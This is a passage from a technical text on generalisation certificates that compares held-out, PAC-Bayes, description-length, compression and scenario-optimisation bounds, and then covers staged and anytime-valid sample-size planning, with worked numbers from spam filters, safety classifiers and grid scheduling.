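Other researchers hoped to do without held-out data. Rivasplata, Tankasali and Szepesvari (2019), in *PAC-Bayes with Backprop*, trained networks by minimising PAC-Bayes bounds and reported a certificate of about 2.3% on MNIST, against a test error of about 1.4%. Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2021), in *Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks*, call a method self-certified if it uses all available data both to learn a predictor and to give it a tight certificate. They took four datasets of 3,751 to 11,183 examples, deleted up to 98% of each at random, and compared a self-certified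 network with an ordinary one tested on a held-out 10%. The PAC-Bayes certificates were competitive with the bounds computed from held-out data, and holding data out hurt accuracy when few examples remained.

The fixed 10% share puts the held-out bound at a disadvantage in this comparison. Deleting 98% of the smallest dataset leaves 75 examples, of which seven or eight are held out. Even a perfect score on eight examples gives a certificate of 0.34 at the confidence level Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues use. They acknowledge that the share could affect their conclusions, though they saw similar results with 20%.

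### Samples of thirty to sixty examples

Training-sample bounds are most likely to have an advantage when examples are scarce. Foong and colleagues tested this on artificial classification problems with one-dimensional inputs and about 30 to 60 examples. To give both kinds of bound their best chance, they used many similar problems to tune the learning algorithm, the prior and the formula of the PAC-Bayes bound. The tuned PAC-Bayes bounds were competitive with the Chernoff held-out bound, but the exact binomial bound gave better guarantees than either.

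Part of the reason lies in how PAC-Bayes bounds are proved. Foong and colleagues showed that, for a given sample and posterior, no bound from the standard proof can be lower than the largest p satisfying

kl(p̂‖p) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)) / n.

When the posterior equals the prior, this is the Chernoff bound, so the standard proof cannot give a bound as tight as the binomial one, and closing the gap would take a new kind of proof. The difference matters on small samples. With one mistake on 20 held-out examples, the certificate is 0.255 by Chernoff and 0.216 by the exact binomial calculation.

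The result makes "we have too little data to hold any out" a weaker argument than it sounds. It does not show that holding data out is always better with 30 examples, because the problems were simple enough to solve with very little data. Foong and colleagues also recount that in 2005 John Langford found held-out bounds tighter than PAC-Bayes bounds on datasets of about 145 examples.

### Neural networks and safety judges

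In October 2025, García-Pérez and colleagues still judged PAC-Bayes certificates for neural networks to be significantly weaker than estimates from an ordinary split into training and test data. Their own results, with priors that use no data, support this. One of their MNIST networks with random noise in its weights had a certificate of 0.335 and a test error of 0.163. Hoeffding's inequality on the 10,000 test images would have given an upper bound of about 0.18 at the same confidence. On CIFAR-10, their best average certificate was 0.738, compared with an error of 0.9 from guessing among the ten categories. They describe their CIFAR-10 results as the first non-vacuous ones for neural networks, apparently meaning the first without a data-trained prior.

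They deliberately left out data-trained priors. They argue that on harder tasks such as CIFAR-10, the method becomes a more complicated train-test split, because nearly all the learning happens while training the prior. Bazinet and colleagues' experiments support this. When they trained the prior for a CIFAR-10 network on 60% or 70% of the training data, the posterior's KL divergence from the prior was only 1.6. The network that Dziugaite and Roy certified in 2017, starting from random weights, had a divergence of about 5,100.

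Lamb and colleagues made the most recent direct comparison, using their safety judges. They held out between 0.1% and 50% of the training data and compared the Chernoff bound on the held-out part with their description-length certificate on the full training set. When the held-out share was small, the description-length certificate was tighter on all four datasets, by up to 0.27 on Egida and 0.24 on OpenAI Moderation. The held-out bound became tighter once about 10% of the data was held out on those two datasets, and about 1% on Aegis. On BeaverTails, the largest dataset, the two bounds differed by no more than 0.03.

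Lamb and colleagues conclude that a competitive held-out bound uses a substantial share of a small dataset. The number of examples is modest, though, at 79 for Egida (10% of the dataset) and about 290 for Aegis (1%).

A held-out set can also give a useful certificate for a judge whose description-length certificate is vacuous. The judges with standard LoRA all had description-length certificates of 1, though their test errors on Egida were about 0.1. Suppose 79 examples were held out, and such a judge, trained on the other 713, made eight mistakes on them. Its Chernoff certificate would be about 0.20, compared with 0.360 for the best description-length certificate on that dataset.

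### Using unlabelled data instead

Labels are often scarcer than examples. Bazinet and colleagues' surrogate method needs labels only to certify the simpler model, and can use unlabelled examples to measure how often that model disagrees with the original. The table gives their results at 99% confidence for a small convolutional network on MNIST and a larger network, ResNet18, on CIFAR-10.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
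|---|---|---|
| Test error of the original network | 0.5% | 5.8% |
| Certificate, surrogate with a held-out bound | 1.8% | 17.4% |
| Certificate, surrogate with a short description | 3.5% | 35.1% |
| Certificate, PAC-Bayes surrogate | 4.8% | 28.1% |
| Certificate, surrogate trained by Pick-to-Learn | 3.9% | 57.1% |

Pick-to-Learn trains on a small subset that it selects from the sample, and its bound depends on the size of that subset.

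The tightest certificates in both columns come from a surrogate that itself relies on held-out data. Bazinet and colleagues train a network of the same design on a random part of the labelled sample, test it on the rest with the exact binomial bound, and measure how often its predictions differ from the original network's. This partly solves the retraining problem, because the original network can train on all the labelled examples, including the surrogate's held-out set, and still get a certificate.

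Disagreement accounts for much of the looseness. On CIFAR-10, the PAC-Bayes surrogate's own error was certified at 14.0%, and the bound on disagreement doubled that to 28.1%. The certificates could have been much tighter if the disagreement sets, with 10,800 images for MNIST and about 9,000 for CIFAR-10, had been labelled. If the original networks made mistakes on these images at the same rate as on the test images, the exact binomial bound would have given about 0.7% for MNIST and 6.5% for CIFAR-10.

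Bazinet and colleagues also certified two language models, DistilBERT and GPT-2, that classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative. Here they trained the surrogate to imitate the original model on the unlabelled reviews, so the surrogate depended on the disagreement set, and the surrogate's description length had to enter the bound twice. They used the Huber loss, which compares predicted probabilities with the correct label and was at most 0.18 in this setting. DistilBERT had a test loss of 0.012 and a certificate of 0.059. GPT-2 had a slightly lower test loss, 0.010, but a certificate of 0.152, because its surrogate was a much poorer imitation. The disagreement set contained nearly three million reviews. Far fewer unlabelled examples are enough when the surrogate does not train on them; on MNIST, the certificates hardly improved beyond one or two thousand images.

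The disagreement bound is useful even if neither model has a certificate. Bazinet and colleagues rounded the weights of both language models to four bits and showed that this changed the error rate by at most about two percentage points.

### Are training-sample bounds worth the trouble?

Dziugaite and colleagues, who did much to improve PAC-Bayes bounds, say that someone who only wants the tightest limit on a classifier's error should train on most of the data and keep a small fraction for a Hoeffding-style estimate. They work on PAC-Bayes bounds to explain generalisation, and they call a held-out bound useless for that purpose because it certifies that a classifier generalises without explaining why.

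Lamb and colleagues similarly complain that two corrections whose descriptions differ a thousandfold in length get the same held-out bound if they make the same number of mistakes. This is a limitation for a researcher who wants to know which kinds of fine-tuning generalise. It doesn't matter much to a company that wants to know how often its judge will be wrong, and it may even be an advantage, because the company can use whichever judge is most accurate.

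The practical argument for training-sample bounds is that a team can compare any number of models on the same sample without invalidating the certificate. But choosing the model with the tightest certificate favours short descriptions over accuracy. Lamb and colleagues compared nine versions of a small correction to Llama Guard 3 1B on each dataset. The average test error was 0.209 when they chose the version with the lowest error on a held-out 10%, and 0.217 when they chose the one with the tightest certificate. The difference was larger on Egida, where the held-out choice had an error of 0.168 and the certificate choice 0.204.

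To certify a single predictor, the held-out bound seems the better default whenever a hundred or so labelled examples can be spared. With fewer, the evidence is mixed, and a training-sample bound may be tighter if the learner needs every example and the prior is good. A team that is unsure can compute both bounds for the filter it trained on 8,000 emails, each with a failure probability of 0.025, and report the smaller certificate. Splitting the failure probability this way raises the held-out margin only from 0.027 to 0.030.

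## The same problem certified before and after the data

Most of the comparisons so far were between bounds from different theories, so part of the difference came from the proofs rather than from waiting for the data. Scenario optimisation, a method engineers use to make decisions from observed conditions, allows a cleaner comparison because it has one bound from before the data and one from after for the same decision, and neither can be lowered much.

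Suppose a grid operator knows the peak demand on 1,000 past days and wants the smallest generating capacity that would have covered all of them. Each day is a *scenario*, an observation of the uncertain conditions, and it imposes the constraint that capacity must be at least that day's peak demand. The *risk* of the operator's decision is the probability that it violates the constraint from a new scenario, which we assume comes independently from the same distribution. Risk is the true error if we count a violated constraint as a mistake.

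Other problems have more variables. *Wait-and-judge scenario optimization* (Campi and Garatti, 2016) describes an investor who divides money among several assets to minimise the worst loss over the observed periods. The variables are the share of the money in each asset and the level that no observed loss may exceed. The risk is the probability that the next period's loss exceeds that level.

The chosen decision satisfies all the observed constraints, so its training error is always zero, and the operator can bound the risk itself before any data arrive. This doesn't contradict the No Free Lunch theorem, because the cost of the decision is still unknown at that point. If demand varies widely, the operator will need a very large capacity to keep the risk within the bound.

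### The advance bound

The operator's capacity has a risk above ε only if all 1,000 observed days stayed below the level that demand exceeds with probability ε. This has probability (1 − ε)¹⁰⁰⁰, which equals one in a million when ε = 1.37%, whatever the distribution of demand.

The general version covers convex problems, in which any mixture of two allowed decisions is also allowed and costs no more than the same mixture of their costs. With N scenarios and d variables,

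P(risk > ε) ≤ Σ (N choose i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summing over i from 0 to d − 1.

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives the advance bound. The sum is the same as in the exact binomial bound for held-out data, with N held-out examples and d − 1 mistakes. A decision with 101 variables, chosen using 1,000 scenarios, therefore gets the same certificate as one that makes 100 mistakes on 1,000 fresh scenarios.

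Whether this is too cautious depends on the number of *support constraints*, the observed constraints whose removal would change the solution. The grid operator has one, from the day with the highest demand. A convex problem with d variables has at most d. If it has exactly d on practically every sample, the formula above holds with equality, so it can't be improved. Many real problems have far fewer, so the formula gives only an upper limit for them.

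### Waiting for the number of support constraints

If we collect N + 1 scenarios and leave one out at random, the solution based on the other N violates the left-out constraint exactly when that constraint is a support constraint of the full problem. The average risk is therefore the average number of support constraints among N + 1 scenarios, divided by N + 1. If a problem with 101 variables usually has about 30 support constraints, its average risk with 1,000 scenarios is about 3%, not 10%.

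A certificate has to cover the decision actually made, so an average isn't enough. Campi and Garatti proved a bound that uses the number k of support constraints found in the actual problem. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, the risk is at most ε(k). Here ε(k) = 1 − t, where t is the only number between 0 and 1 that solves

(δ/(N + 1)) Σ (m choose k) tᵐ⁻ᵏ = (N choose k) tᴺ⁻ᵏ, summing over m from k to N.

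The approach is called "wait-and-judge". The operator can write down the whole function before collecting any data, but doesn't know which of its values will apply. The same is true of the list of 2,001 possible certificates for a held-out set. The equation doesn't contain the number of variables.

In a convex problem, only constraints that the solution satisfies with equality can be support constraints. To count the support constraints, one removes each of these candidates in turn and checks whether the solution changes. The proof also requires the problem to be *non-degenerate*, meaning that the support constraints alone give the same solution as the full set. Campi and Garatti consider this a mild condition for convex problems, but it often fails for non-convex ones. Later work relaxed this condition and added a lower limit on the risk. *Scen-Opt* (2026), which describes a software toolbox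 that computes both limits, notes that only the upper limit is guaranteed to hold when a problem is degenerate.

### The smallest sphere around 1,000 points

Campi and Garatti drew 1,000 points from a normal distribution in 100 dimensions and computed the smallest sphere that contains them all. The variables are the 100 coordinates of the centre and the radius, so d is 101. The risk is the probability that a new point falls outside the sphere. The support constraints were the 28 points on the sphere's surface. Because they knew the distribution, Campi and Garatti could also work out the actual risk.

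They set δ to one in a million. The last column of the table applies the same formulas with δ = 0.05.

| | δ = one in a million | δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Advance bound for 101 variables | 15.17% | 11.7% |
| Bound after finding 28 support constraints | 6.71% | 4.6% |
| Bound if 28 had been certain beforehand | 5.97% | 3.7% |
| Actual risk | 3.67% | 3.67% |

Counting the support constraints after seeing the data lowered the bound from 15.17% to 6.71%. An advance bound of 6.71% for 101 variables would require about 2,300 points, about 1,300 more than the sample contained.

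The bound is 6.71% rather than 5.97% because the number 28 is learned from the data instead of known beforehand. Someone who knew that the problem always has 28 support constraints could guarantee 6.71% with about 890 points, so learning the number takes about 110 of the 1,000 points. A better theorem could lower the bound to 5.97% at best. To see why, take a problem with 28 variables that always has 28 support constraints, and add 73 dummy variables. It now has 101 variables and still has 28 support constraints, and 5.97% is exact for it. Therefore, no function ε(k) that is valid for every problem with 101 variables can be lower than 5.97% at k = 28.

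The remaining difference, between 5.97% and 3.67%, comes mostly from requiring near-certainty, and it almost disappears at δ = 0.05. Campi and Garatti repeated the experiment 500 times and found between 20 and 43 support constraints each time. The actual risk was always below the bound and averaged 44% of it.

Both scenario bounds are much tighter than a uniform convergence bound. Spheres in 100 dimensions have VC dimension 101, and the VC bound given earlier for predictors that fit every example comes to about 1.2 here, which is vacuous. The VC bound is looser because it must hold for every sphere that contains the sample, including badly chosen ones, while the scenario bounds need to hold only for the smallest.

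### Why the observed number can't go into the advance formula

Finding 28 support constraints does not justify putting d = 28 into the advance formula and reporting 5.97%. Campi and Garatti give a two-variable counterexample to this kind of substitution, in which the task is to find the lowest point in the plane that lies on or above every observed curve. Most curves are U-shaped, but a fraction p are V-shaped and lie higher up.

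If the sample contains no V-shaped curve, the solution is at the bottom of the highest U. If it contains exactly one V, the solution is at the tip of that V. Both cases have one support constraint, and in both the solution violates practically all the other V-shaped constraints, so the risk is at least p.

With 1,000 curves and δ = 0.05, the advance formula for one variable gives 0.30%. If p is just above that, the probability of drawing no V is about 0.05, which is all that the formula allows for, but the probability of drawing exactly one is about 0.15. Anyone who finds one support constraint and reports a risk of at most 0.30% will therefore be wrong on about 20% of samples instead of 5%. Finding one support constraint justifies a lower risk bound when the problem always has one than when it only happened to have one in this sample.

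The after-the-data bound can also be worse than the advance bound. In the sphere problem, ε(k) is below 15.17% for k up to about 92, but it rises to about 16.3% at k = 101. No valid function ε(k) can be lower than the advance bound for every k. Some problems with 101 variables always have 101 support constraints, and for them the advance bound is exact. If ε(101) were below 15.17%, the after-the-data bound would fail on those problems more than one time in a million. In 2016 Campi and Garatti left open whether a function could be lower than the advance bound for some k without being higher for any.

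### A test on Spanish electricity demand

In *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints*, Gallo, Zoggia and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of bound on real data. Their problem is to decide which of four generators to run in each hour of the day, and at what power, to meet demand at the lowest cost. Each scenario is one weekday's hourly demand in Spain, and the data cover 2,870 weekdays from 2014 to 2024. They solved the problem for twelve overlapping three-month seasons, using half the days to make the decision and the other half to estimate its risk.

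Switching generators on and off makes the problem non-convex, so its 480 variables no longer limit the number of support constraints. Such problems generally have no useful advance bound. But here, a schedule that meets the highest observed demand in each hour meets demand on every observed day, so at most 24 days can affect the solution. Gallo and colleagues proved that the advance formula holds with 24 in place of d. For the roughly 360 days in each problem and a δ of one in a million, it gives a bound of about 15%.

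One day often has the highest demand in several of the 24 hours, so fewer than 24 days usually matter, and waiting for the data gives a tighter bound. The advance bound was the loosest of those compared, and all the bounds were above the estimated risk.

Finding a small set of days that determines the schedule took 4 hours and 33 minutes on average, because it meant removing days one by one and solving the whole problem again each time. Counting the different days that set an hourly maximum took half a millisecond. The quick count can be too high, but the bound stays valid because ε(k) increases with k. In this test the two counts were close. Many problems have no such shortcut. *Online Complexity Estimation for Repetitive Scenario Design* (2025) notes that the time to find the relevant number typically grows exponentially with the number of scenarios.

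### Sample compression

The 28 points on the sphere's surface are enough to reconstruct it without the other 972. Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth studied the same property in learning algorithms in 1986, under the name *sample compression*. A learner compresses its sample if some subset of the examples is enough to reconstruct its predictor. A support vector machine does this because its boundary depends only on the support vectors, which are the examples nearest to the boundary or on the wrong side of it.

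Suppose 20 of 10,000 emails are enough to reconstruct a filter, and the filter classifies the other 9,980 correctly. If someone had chosen the 20 in advance, the rest would be a held-out set, and a filter with true error above ε would classify all of it correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)⁹⁹⁸⁰. But the learner chose the 20 after seeing all the emails, and there are about 4 × 10⁶¹ ways to choose them. A union bound over all these choices, and over all sizes of the subset, limits the true error to about 1.5% at δ = 0.05.

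The filter gets a much better bound if the learner's choice of examples is also stable. Paccagnan and Tirlea (2026), in *Preferent Compression Bounds Are Tight*, call a compression *preferent* if discarding any unselected examples leaves the selection unchanged. The smallest sphere has this property, since removing points from its interior doesn't change which points are on its surface. For preferent compressions, Campi and Garatti (2023), in *Compression, Generalization and Learning*, proved a bound with almost the same equation as the wait-and-judge theorem. For 20 emails out of 10,000, this bound is about 0.36%, less than a quarter of the union bound.

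The union bound is looser because it adds up the failure probabilities of all 4 × 10⁶¹ subsets, although the learner selects only one of them on any given sample. Paccagnan and Tirlea avoid this with a short proof that considers samples of every size up to N. At each size, the events in which the learner selects different subsets can't happen together, so their probabilities add up to at most 1. Preference links each size to the next. If the current selection has risk above ε, the probability that it stays selected when another example arrives is below 1 − ε.

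### Pick-to-Learn

Ordinary neural network training doesn't compress its sample, because every example affects the weights. Paccagnan, Campi and Garatti (2023), in *The Pick-to-Learn Algorithm*, found a way to wrap any learning algorithm in a loop that makes it a preferent compression:

1. Start with a predictor that doesn't depend on the sample.
2. Test it on all the examples not yet selected, and select the one it handles worst.
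3. Train on the selected examples only.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the predictor handles all the unselected examples well enough, for example by classifying them correctly.

The certificate depends only on the sample size, δ and the number of selected examples. With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.035, selecting 50 gives a certificate of about 7.6%, selecting 100 gives 13.5% and selecting 300 gives 35%. The certificate is never below the fraction of the sample selected. The method uses all the examples both to train the predictor and to certify it, but it has to retrain after every selection.

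Paccagnan and colleagues tested the method on telling the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, a task Dziugaite and Roy had used for their PAC-Bayes bounds. They split the 60,000 training images into 60 sets of 1,000 and trained a network with three hidden layers on each. The certificates were at least as good as those from held-out data and from PAC-Bayes bounds, and the networks were more accurate on new images. *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to the design of controllers, where data for a separate safety test may be scarce.

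Samples of 1,000 favour Pick-to-Learn, because holding examples out of a small sample hurts accuracy. The task is also easy enough for a network to learn from a small part of the sample. The method does less well on harder tasks, because a network that has to select a large share of its examples before it gets the rest right can't have a low certificate. In the comparison by Bazinet and colleagues described earlier, Pick-to-Learn gave the loosest of the four certificates on CIFAR-10.

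The loop can't stop earlier, because the original bound requires zero errors on the unselected examples, as *Sample Compression Unleashed* (2024) points out. Bazinet and colleagues use a compression bound that allows errors. It adds a margin to the error rate on the unselected examples, as a held-out bound does, but this margin must also account for the choice of subset. For 20 emails out of 10,000, the margin is about 8.9 percentage points, so stopping early is worthwhile only if it greatly reduces the number of selected examples.

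### When an advance bound exists

For some problems, a useful bound is possible only after seeing the data. Campi and Garatti consider the smallest convex region that contains a sample of points in the plane. This region is a polygon whose corners are the support constraints. If the points come from the edge of a circle, every one is a corner, and every new point falls outside the polygon. The risk is then 1 however many points there are, so no advance bound below 1 can hold for every distribution. But when they drew 250 points from a normal distribution, the polygon had only 10 corners. With δ set to one in a million, the bound computed from the sample was 14.7%, and it required no knowledge of the distribution.

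Garatti, Falsone and colleagues (2026) explain in *Scenario theory for multi-criteria data-driven decision making* when a bound can be given before seeing the data. They study decisions that must satisfy several criteria at once, such as a joint plan for several organisations that each have their own requirements and data. The simplest way to bound the risk of violating any criterion is to add up a separate bound for each. With 40 criteria, 1,500 scenarios for each and one support constraint per criterion, this gives a bound of 69.7% at a δ of one in ten million. Garatti and colleagues reduce the bound to 6.04% by treating the criteria together.

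Both figures depend on the observed numbers of support constraints. To certify the decision in advance, a team has to assume the worst possible numbers, and Garatti and colleagues write that this is impossible in general without prior information about them. A known limit on their total is enough, and it also lets the team calculate how many scenarios to collect. The number of variables provides such a limit in a convex problem, and the 24 hours in a day provided one in the Spanish electricity problem. If there is no limit, or if it is far above the usual number, the team may do better to collect its scenarios in stages.

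## Choosing a sample size when the bound is not yet known

A team that orders labelled emails has to say how many it wants. With an advance bound, it picks the largest gap it can accept and solves for n. Doing the same with the description-length bound gives

n ≥ (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2ε²,

where L is the length in bits of the filter that training will produce. For a gap of 0.05 at δ = 0.05, this is about 14,500 emails if L is 100 and about 139,000 if L is 1,000. The team must place its order before it can find out L.

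### Three ways to buy data

The safest plan is to budget for the worst case, which for the blacklists means spending $13,900 on 139,000 emails. If training then produces a 100-bit filter, the team has bought almost ten times as many emails as it needed.

The team could also commit to a sample size it can afford and accept whatever certificate results. With 10,000 emails, the limit on the gap is 0.060 for a 100-bit filter and 0.187 for a 1,000-bit one. Both exceed 0.05, so the team would have spent $1,000 and still be unable to show its customer that the gap is at most 0.05.

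A team that commits to a sample size should still use everything it learns afterwards. *A Posteriori Probabilistic Bounds of Convex Scenario Programs with Validation Tests* (Shang and You, 2019) combines the number of support constraints with the results of testing the decision on further scenarios. The resulting bound is never higher than the wait-and-judge bound, which uses the support constraints alone. In the paper's tests on aircraft control, the bound depended mostly on the support constraints when there were few test scenarios and mostly on the test results when there were many. This method suits a grid operator who has already fixed the generating capacity and can test it against new days of demand.

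The remaining option is to collect data in stages and stop once the certificate is good enough. This can save a lot of data, but the certificates need a correction.

### Stopping at the first good certificate

Suppose a fixed filter has a true error just above 10%, so any certificate that its error is at most 10% is false. A team that wants such a certificate tests the filter on 5,000 emails. The exact binomial bound at δ = 0.05 gives one on about 5% of samples of that size. If it doesn't, the team buys another 5,000 emails and tests the filter on all 10,000. The chance of a false certificate at one size or the other is about 8%, and further stages increase it.

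Each certificate is valid at a sample size fixed in advance, but the team's final sample size depends on the data because the team stops when the data look favourable. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) warns of the same problem with stopping a training run once its certificate is small enough, or choosing among saved versions of a network by their certificates.

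Another weighted union bound, this time over stages, fixes the problem. Before collecting any data, the team gives each stage its own share of δ, with the shares totalling at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the certificates for all stages are true simultaneously, so the team may stop at any stage. The team can keep emails from earlier stages in the sample because the union bound doesn't require the stages to be independent.

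Suppose the sample size starts at 5,000 and doubles at each stage, and successive stages get 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on of δ = 0.05. The table gives the limit on the gap at each stage.

| Emails | Share of δ | Limit, 100-bit filter | Limit, 1,000-bit filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.025 | 0.085 | 0.264 |
| 10,000 | 0.0125 | 0.061 | 0.187 |
| 20,000 | 0.0063 | 0.043 | 0.132 |
| 40,000 | 0.0031 | | 0.093 |
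| 80,000 | 0.0016 | | 0.066 |
| 160,000 | 0.0008 | | 0.047 |

A learner that produces 100-bit filters stops at 20,000 emails, which cost $2,000 instead of the $13,900 needed for the worst-case plan. One that produces 1,000-bit filters stops at 160,000 emails, 21,000 more than that plan requires.

Almost all of this excess comes from doubling the sample size, which jumps from 80,000 emails past the size the team needed. Dividing δ adds very little, because by the sixth stage ln(1/δ) has risen only from 3.0 to 7.2, and the bound adds it to 693 for the description. Since no blacklist needs more than 1,000 bits under the simplest code, the team could set the last stage at about 140,000 emails and would then never buy much more than the worst-case plan requires.

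The team has to fix each stage's share of δ before the first stage. If it uses all of δ on its first certificate and then decides to buy more emails, it can't get another certificate at the same overall confidence.

The table assumes that the description stays the same length as the sample grows, but it may get longer, because a learner with more emails can find evidence about rarer words and mark more of them. If the description grew by one bit for every 100 emails, the limit on the gap would never fall below 0.059, and the team would never reach its target. A blacklist's description can't keep growing like this, because it is at most 1,000 bits long. For a learner without such a cap, the team needs to set a maximum sample size at which it gives up.

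A target for the error is riskier than a target for the gap, since with coin-flip labels no number of emails would reach it.

### Incremental scenario optimisation

Collecting more data than needed is more serious when each observation is an experiment. Garatti and Campi, in *Dataset Size Tuning in Scenario Optimization*, mention a NASA experiment that cost $12,000 per scenario. They point out that collecting 2,447 scenarios at three a day takes more than two years.

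In 2019 Garatti and Campi, in *Complexity-based modulation of the data-set in scenario optimization*, turned the wait-and-judge theorem into a method for deciding when to stop. For a convex problem with d variables, the user chooses the acceptable risk ε and the confidence parameter δ, and calculates a list of sample sizes N₀, N₁, …, N_d. The method then runs as follows:

1. Collect N₀ scenarios and solve the problem.
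2. Count the support constraints. If there are none, stop and use the solution.
3. Otherwise, add scenarios until there are N₁, solve again, and stop if there is at most one support constraint.
4. Continue in the same way, stopping at N_j scenarios if there are at most j support constraints.

It must stop by N_d, because a convex problem never has more than d support constraints.

The method divides δ equally among the d + 1 stages. It sets N_j large enough that a solution with at most j support constraints has a risk of at most ε, except with probability δ/(d + 1). Any valid N_j must be at least the number of scenarios that the advance formula requires for j variables. This follows from the dummy-variable argument used for the sphere problem, because the method would always stop at stage j on a problem with j support constraints and d − j dummy variables.

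For 77 variables, a risk of 5% and a δ of one in a million, the advance formula requires 2,498 scenarios. The incremental method makes its first check at 406 scenarios, and the lower limit for that stage is 270. *Complexity is an effective observable to tune early stopping in scenario optimization* (Garatti, Carè and Campi, 2020) also gives a more complicated way to calculate the sizes that removes about a third of the excess over the lower limits.

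The method was tested on a problem with 77 variables. The task was to control four masses joined by springs, under random disturbances, so that neither the masses nor the springs moved too far. Over 300 runs, the method used 1,107 scenarios on average and always fewer than 1,295, and the risk was below 5% in every run.

Garatti and Campi chose their 2019 example to be less predictable. Each scenario consists of 50 numbers, and the task is to set 50 limits as low as possible without any observed number exceeding its limit. In about 5% of the scenarios, a random amount shifts all 50 numbers together. One scenario with a large upward shift can determine many of the limits, so the number of support constraints varies over almost the whole possible range. The advance formula requires 1,801 scenarios. The incremental method used an average of 802 scenarios over 1,000 runs.

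The method needs more data than the fixed plan when there are nearly as many support constraints as variables. With 80 variables, Garatti and colleagues found that N_j is noticeably above the advance figure once j passes about 70. A problem that always has 80 support constraints therefore goes through every stage and ends with a larger sample than the fixed plan requires. They reduce this excess by splitting δ equally between the advance bound and the stages. No stage then needs a larger sample than the advance bound requires at δ/2, which is only slightly more than it requires at δ. The split slightly increases the sizes for small j.

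Other staged methods test each solution on new scenarios and stop when one passes. These methods can save a lot of computing time, because they solve small problems and testing is quick. But the test scenarios don't help improve the solution, and after several failed tests the total number of scenarios can exceed the number in the fixed plan. The incremental method uses every scenario for the decision, though it may have to solve the full problem many times and count the support constraints each time. Garatti and colleagues claim that it saves scenarios, not computing time.

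### When the sample size depends on the best predictor

Learning theorists met the same problem in classes for which no sample size can be fixed in advance. The standard definition of learnability requires that, for a given accuracy and confidence, one sample size work for every distribution and every target. *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1989) showed that a finite VC dimension is the essential condition for such a sample size to exist.

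*Nonuniform learnability* is a weaker requirement because it lets the sample size depend on the predictor h that the learner is compared with. A class is nonuniformly learnable if there are a learner and a sample size n(ε, δ, h) for each h in the class such that, under every distribution, a learner given n(ε, δ, h) examples has true error at most ε above that of h, with probability at least 1 − δ. The most important comparison is with the best predictor in the class, but we don't know which predictor that is, so we don't know how large a sample it requires.

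The class of all spam filters that can be written as computer programs has infinite VC dimension, because a long enough program can store any list of answers. The description-length bound still covers the whole class, because every program has a finite length. If computing time is unlimited and the learner always picks the program with the lowest certificate, about 22,000 emails are enough to come within 0.05 of the best program's error at δ = 0.05 when the best program is 100 bits long. About 160,000 are enough when it is 1,000 bits long.

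Staged collection solves only part of this problem. The certificate bounds the error of the program the learner found, so the team knows when that program is good enough. But the team can't tell whether the learner would find a longer and much better program with ten times the data. The exception is when some program makes no mistakes, because a certificate close to zero then also shows that the learner is close to the best possible error.

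In *Results on learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension*, Linial, Mansour and Rivest introduced this approach in learning theory under the name *dynamic sampling*. Their learner may examine more examples when the target is more complex. They used dynamic sampling to prove that several classes with infinite VC dimension are learnable.

Drawing the sample in stages can also help for classes where a sufficient sample size can be set in advance. Schuurmans and Greiner (1995), in *Sequential PAC Learning*, studied learners that take one labelled example at a time and decide when to stop. Such a learner can propose a rule, test it on the examples that arrive next, and replace it if it makes too many mistakes. It returns a rule once the tests have gone well for long enough. The guarantee is the same as for a fixed sample, and the learner often needs fewer examples on average than the standard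 fixed sizes.

They also proved that in the worst case the saving is at most a constant factor, or possibly a logarithmic one. On the hardest distributions, a learner needs nearly all the examples, whatever its stopping rule. In the *Practical PAC Learning* (1995) experiments, sequential learners needed many times fewer examples than earlier methods because the test problems were easier than the worst case.

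If the learner knows how the inputs are distributed, it can sometimes reach its target with certainty, as Schuurmans and Greiner note in *Sequential Learning*. Suppose some threshold on a score separates spam from other email perfectly. The learner can stop once less than 5% of all emails score between the highest-scoring good email and the lowest-scoring spam it has seen. Any threshold in that range has an error below 5%, so δ is zero. The number of emails the learner needs still depends on which ones it happens to draw.

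In *Progressive Rademacher Sampling*, Elomaa and Kääriäinen (2002) repeatedly doubled the sample until its Rademacher complexity, estimated by training on randomly flipped labels, fell below a threshold. Their predictors were two-level decision trees. The T2 algorithm finds the tree of this kind with the fewest training mistakes, which makes it feasible to find the best fit to the random labels. On census data, the method required about 60,000 examples, while a VC bound required about 2.6 million.

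The proof behind the method has large constants. A threshold of ε guarantees only that every gap is below 5ε, and the first sample must contain at least (4/ε²) ln(4/δ) examples. For a guaranteed gap of 0.05 at δ = 0.05, the first sample would need about 175,000 examples, which is more than the worst-case plan for the blacklists requires. The method saves examples only for classes whose worst-case sample size is much larger.

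### Certificates that hold at every sample size

If the team wants to be able to stop after any email, it needs an *anytime-valid* or *time-uniform* bound, which holds for all sample sizes at once. One way to get such a bound is to treat every sample size as a stage. *More PAC-Bayes bounds* (2023) gives size n a share of δ equal to 6δ/(π²n²), and these shares add up to δ over all n. This adds 2 ln(πn/√6) to ln(1/δ), or about 20 at n = 20,000.

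Chugg, Wang and Ramdas (2023), in *A unified recipe for deriving (time-uniform) PAC-Bayes bounds*, avoid dividing δ at all. Their method is easiest to understand as a gambler betting that a predictor's training error is misleadingly low. After t examples, the gambler's capital is

exp(η × t × (true error − training error) − η²t/8),

where the gambler fixes the stake η > 0 in advance. The capital starts at 1, and the second term is large enough that it cannot grow on average. Markov's inequality implies that at any one time, the capital is 1/δ or more with probability at most δ. An inequality that Jean Ville proved in 1939 gives the same δ for the probability that the capital *ever* reaches 1/δ. To cover all predictors, Chugg and colleagues average the capital over the prior. With probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior Q then satisfies

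gap ≤ η/8 + (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)) / ηt

at every sample size t.

The best choice of η depends on t, but we have to fix η before we know when we will stop. If we know the gap ε we want, we can set η = 4ε. The bound then falls to ε when t reaches (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)) / (2ε²). For a single predictor with an L-bit description, the KL divergence is L ln 2, so this is the formula at the start of this section. The team can check after every email and will stop at the sample size it would have ordered if it had known L from the start.

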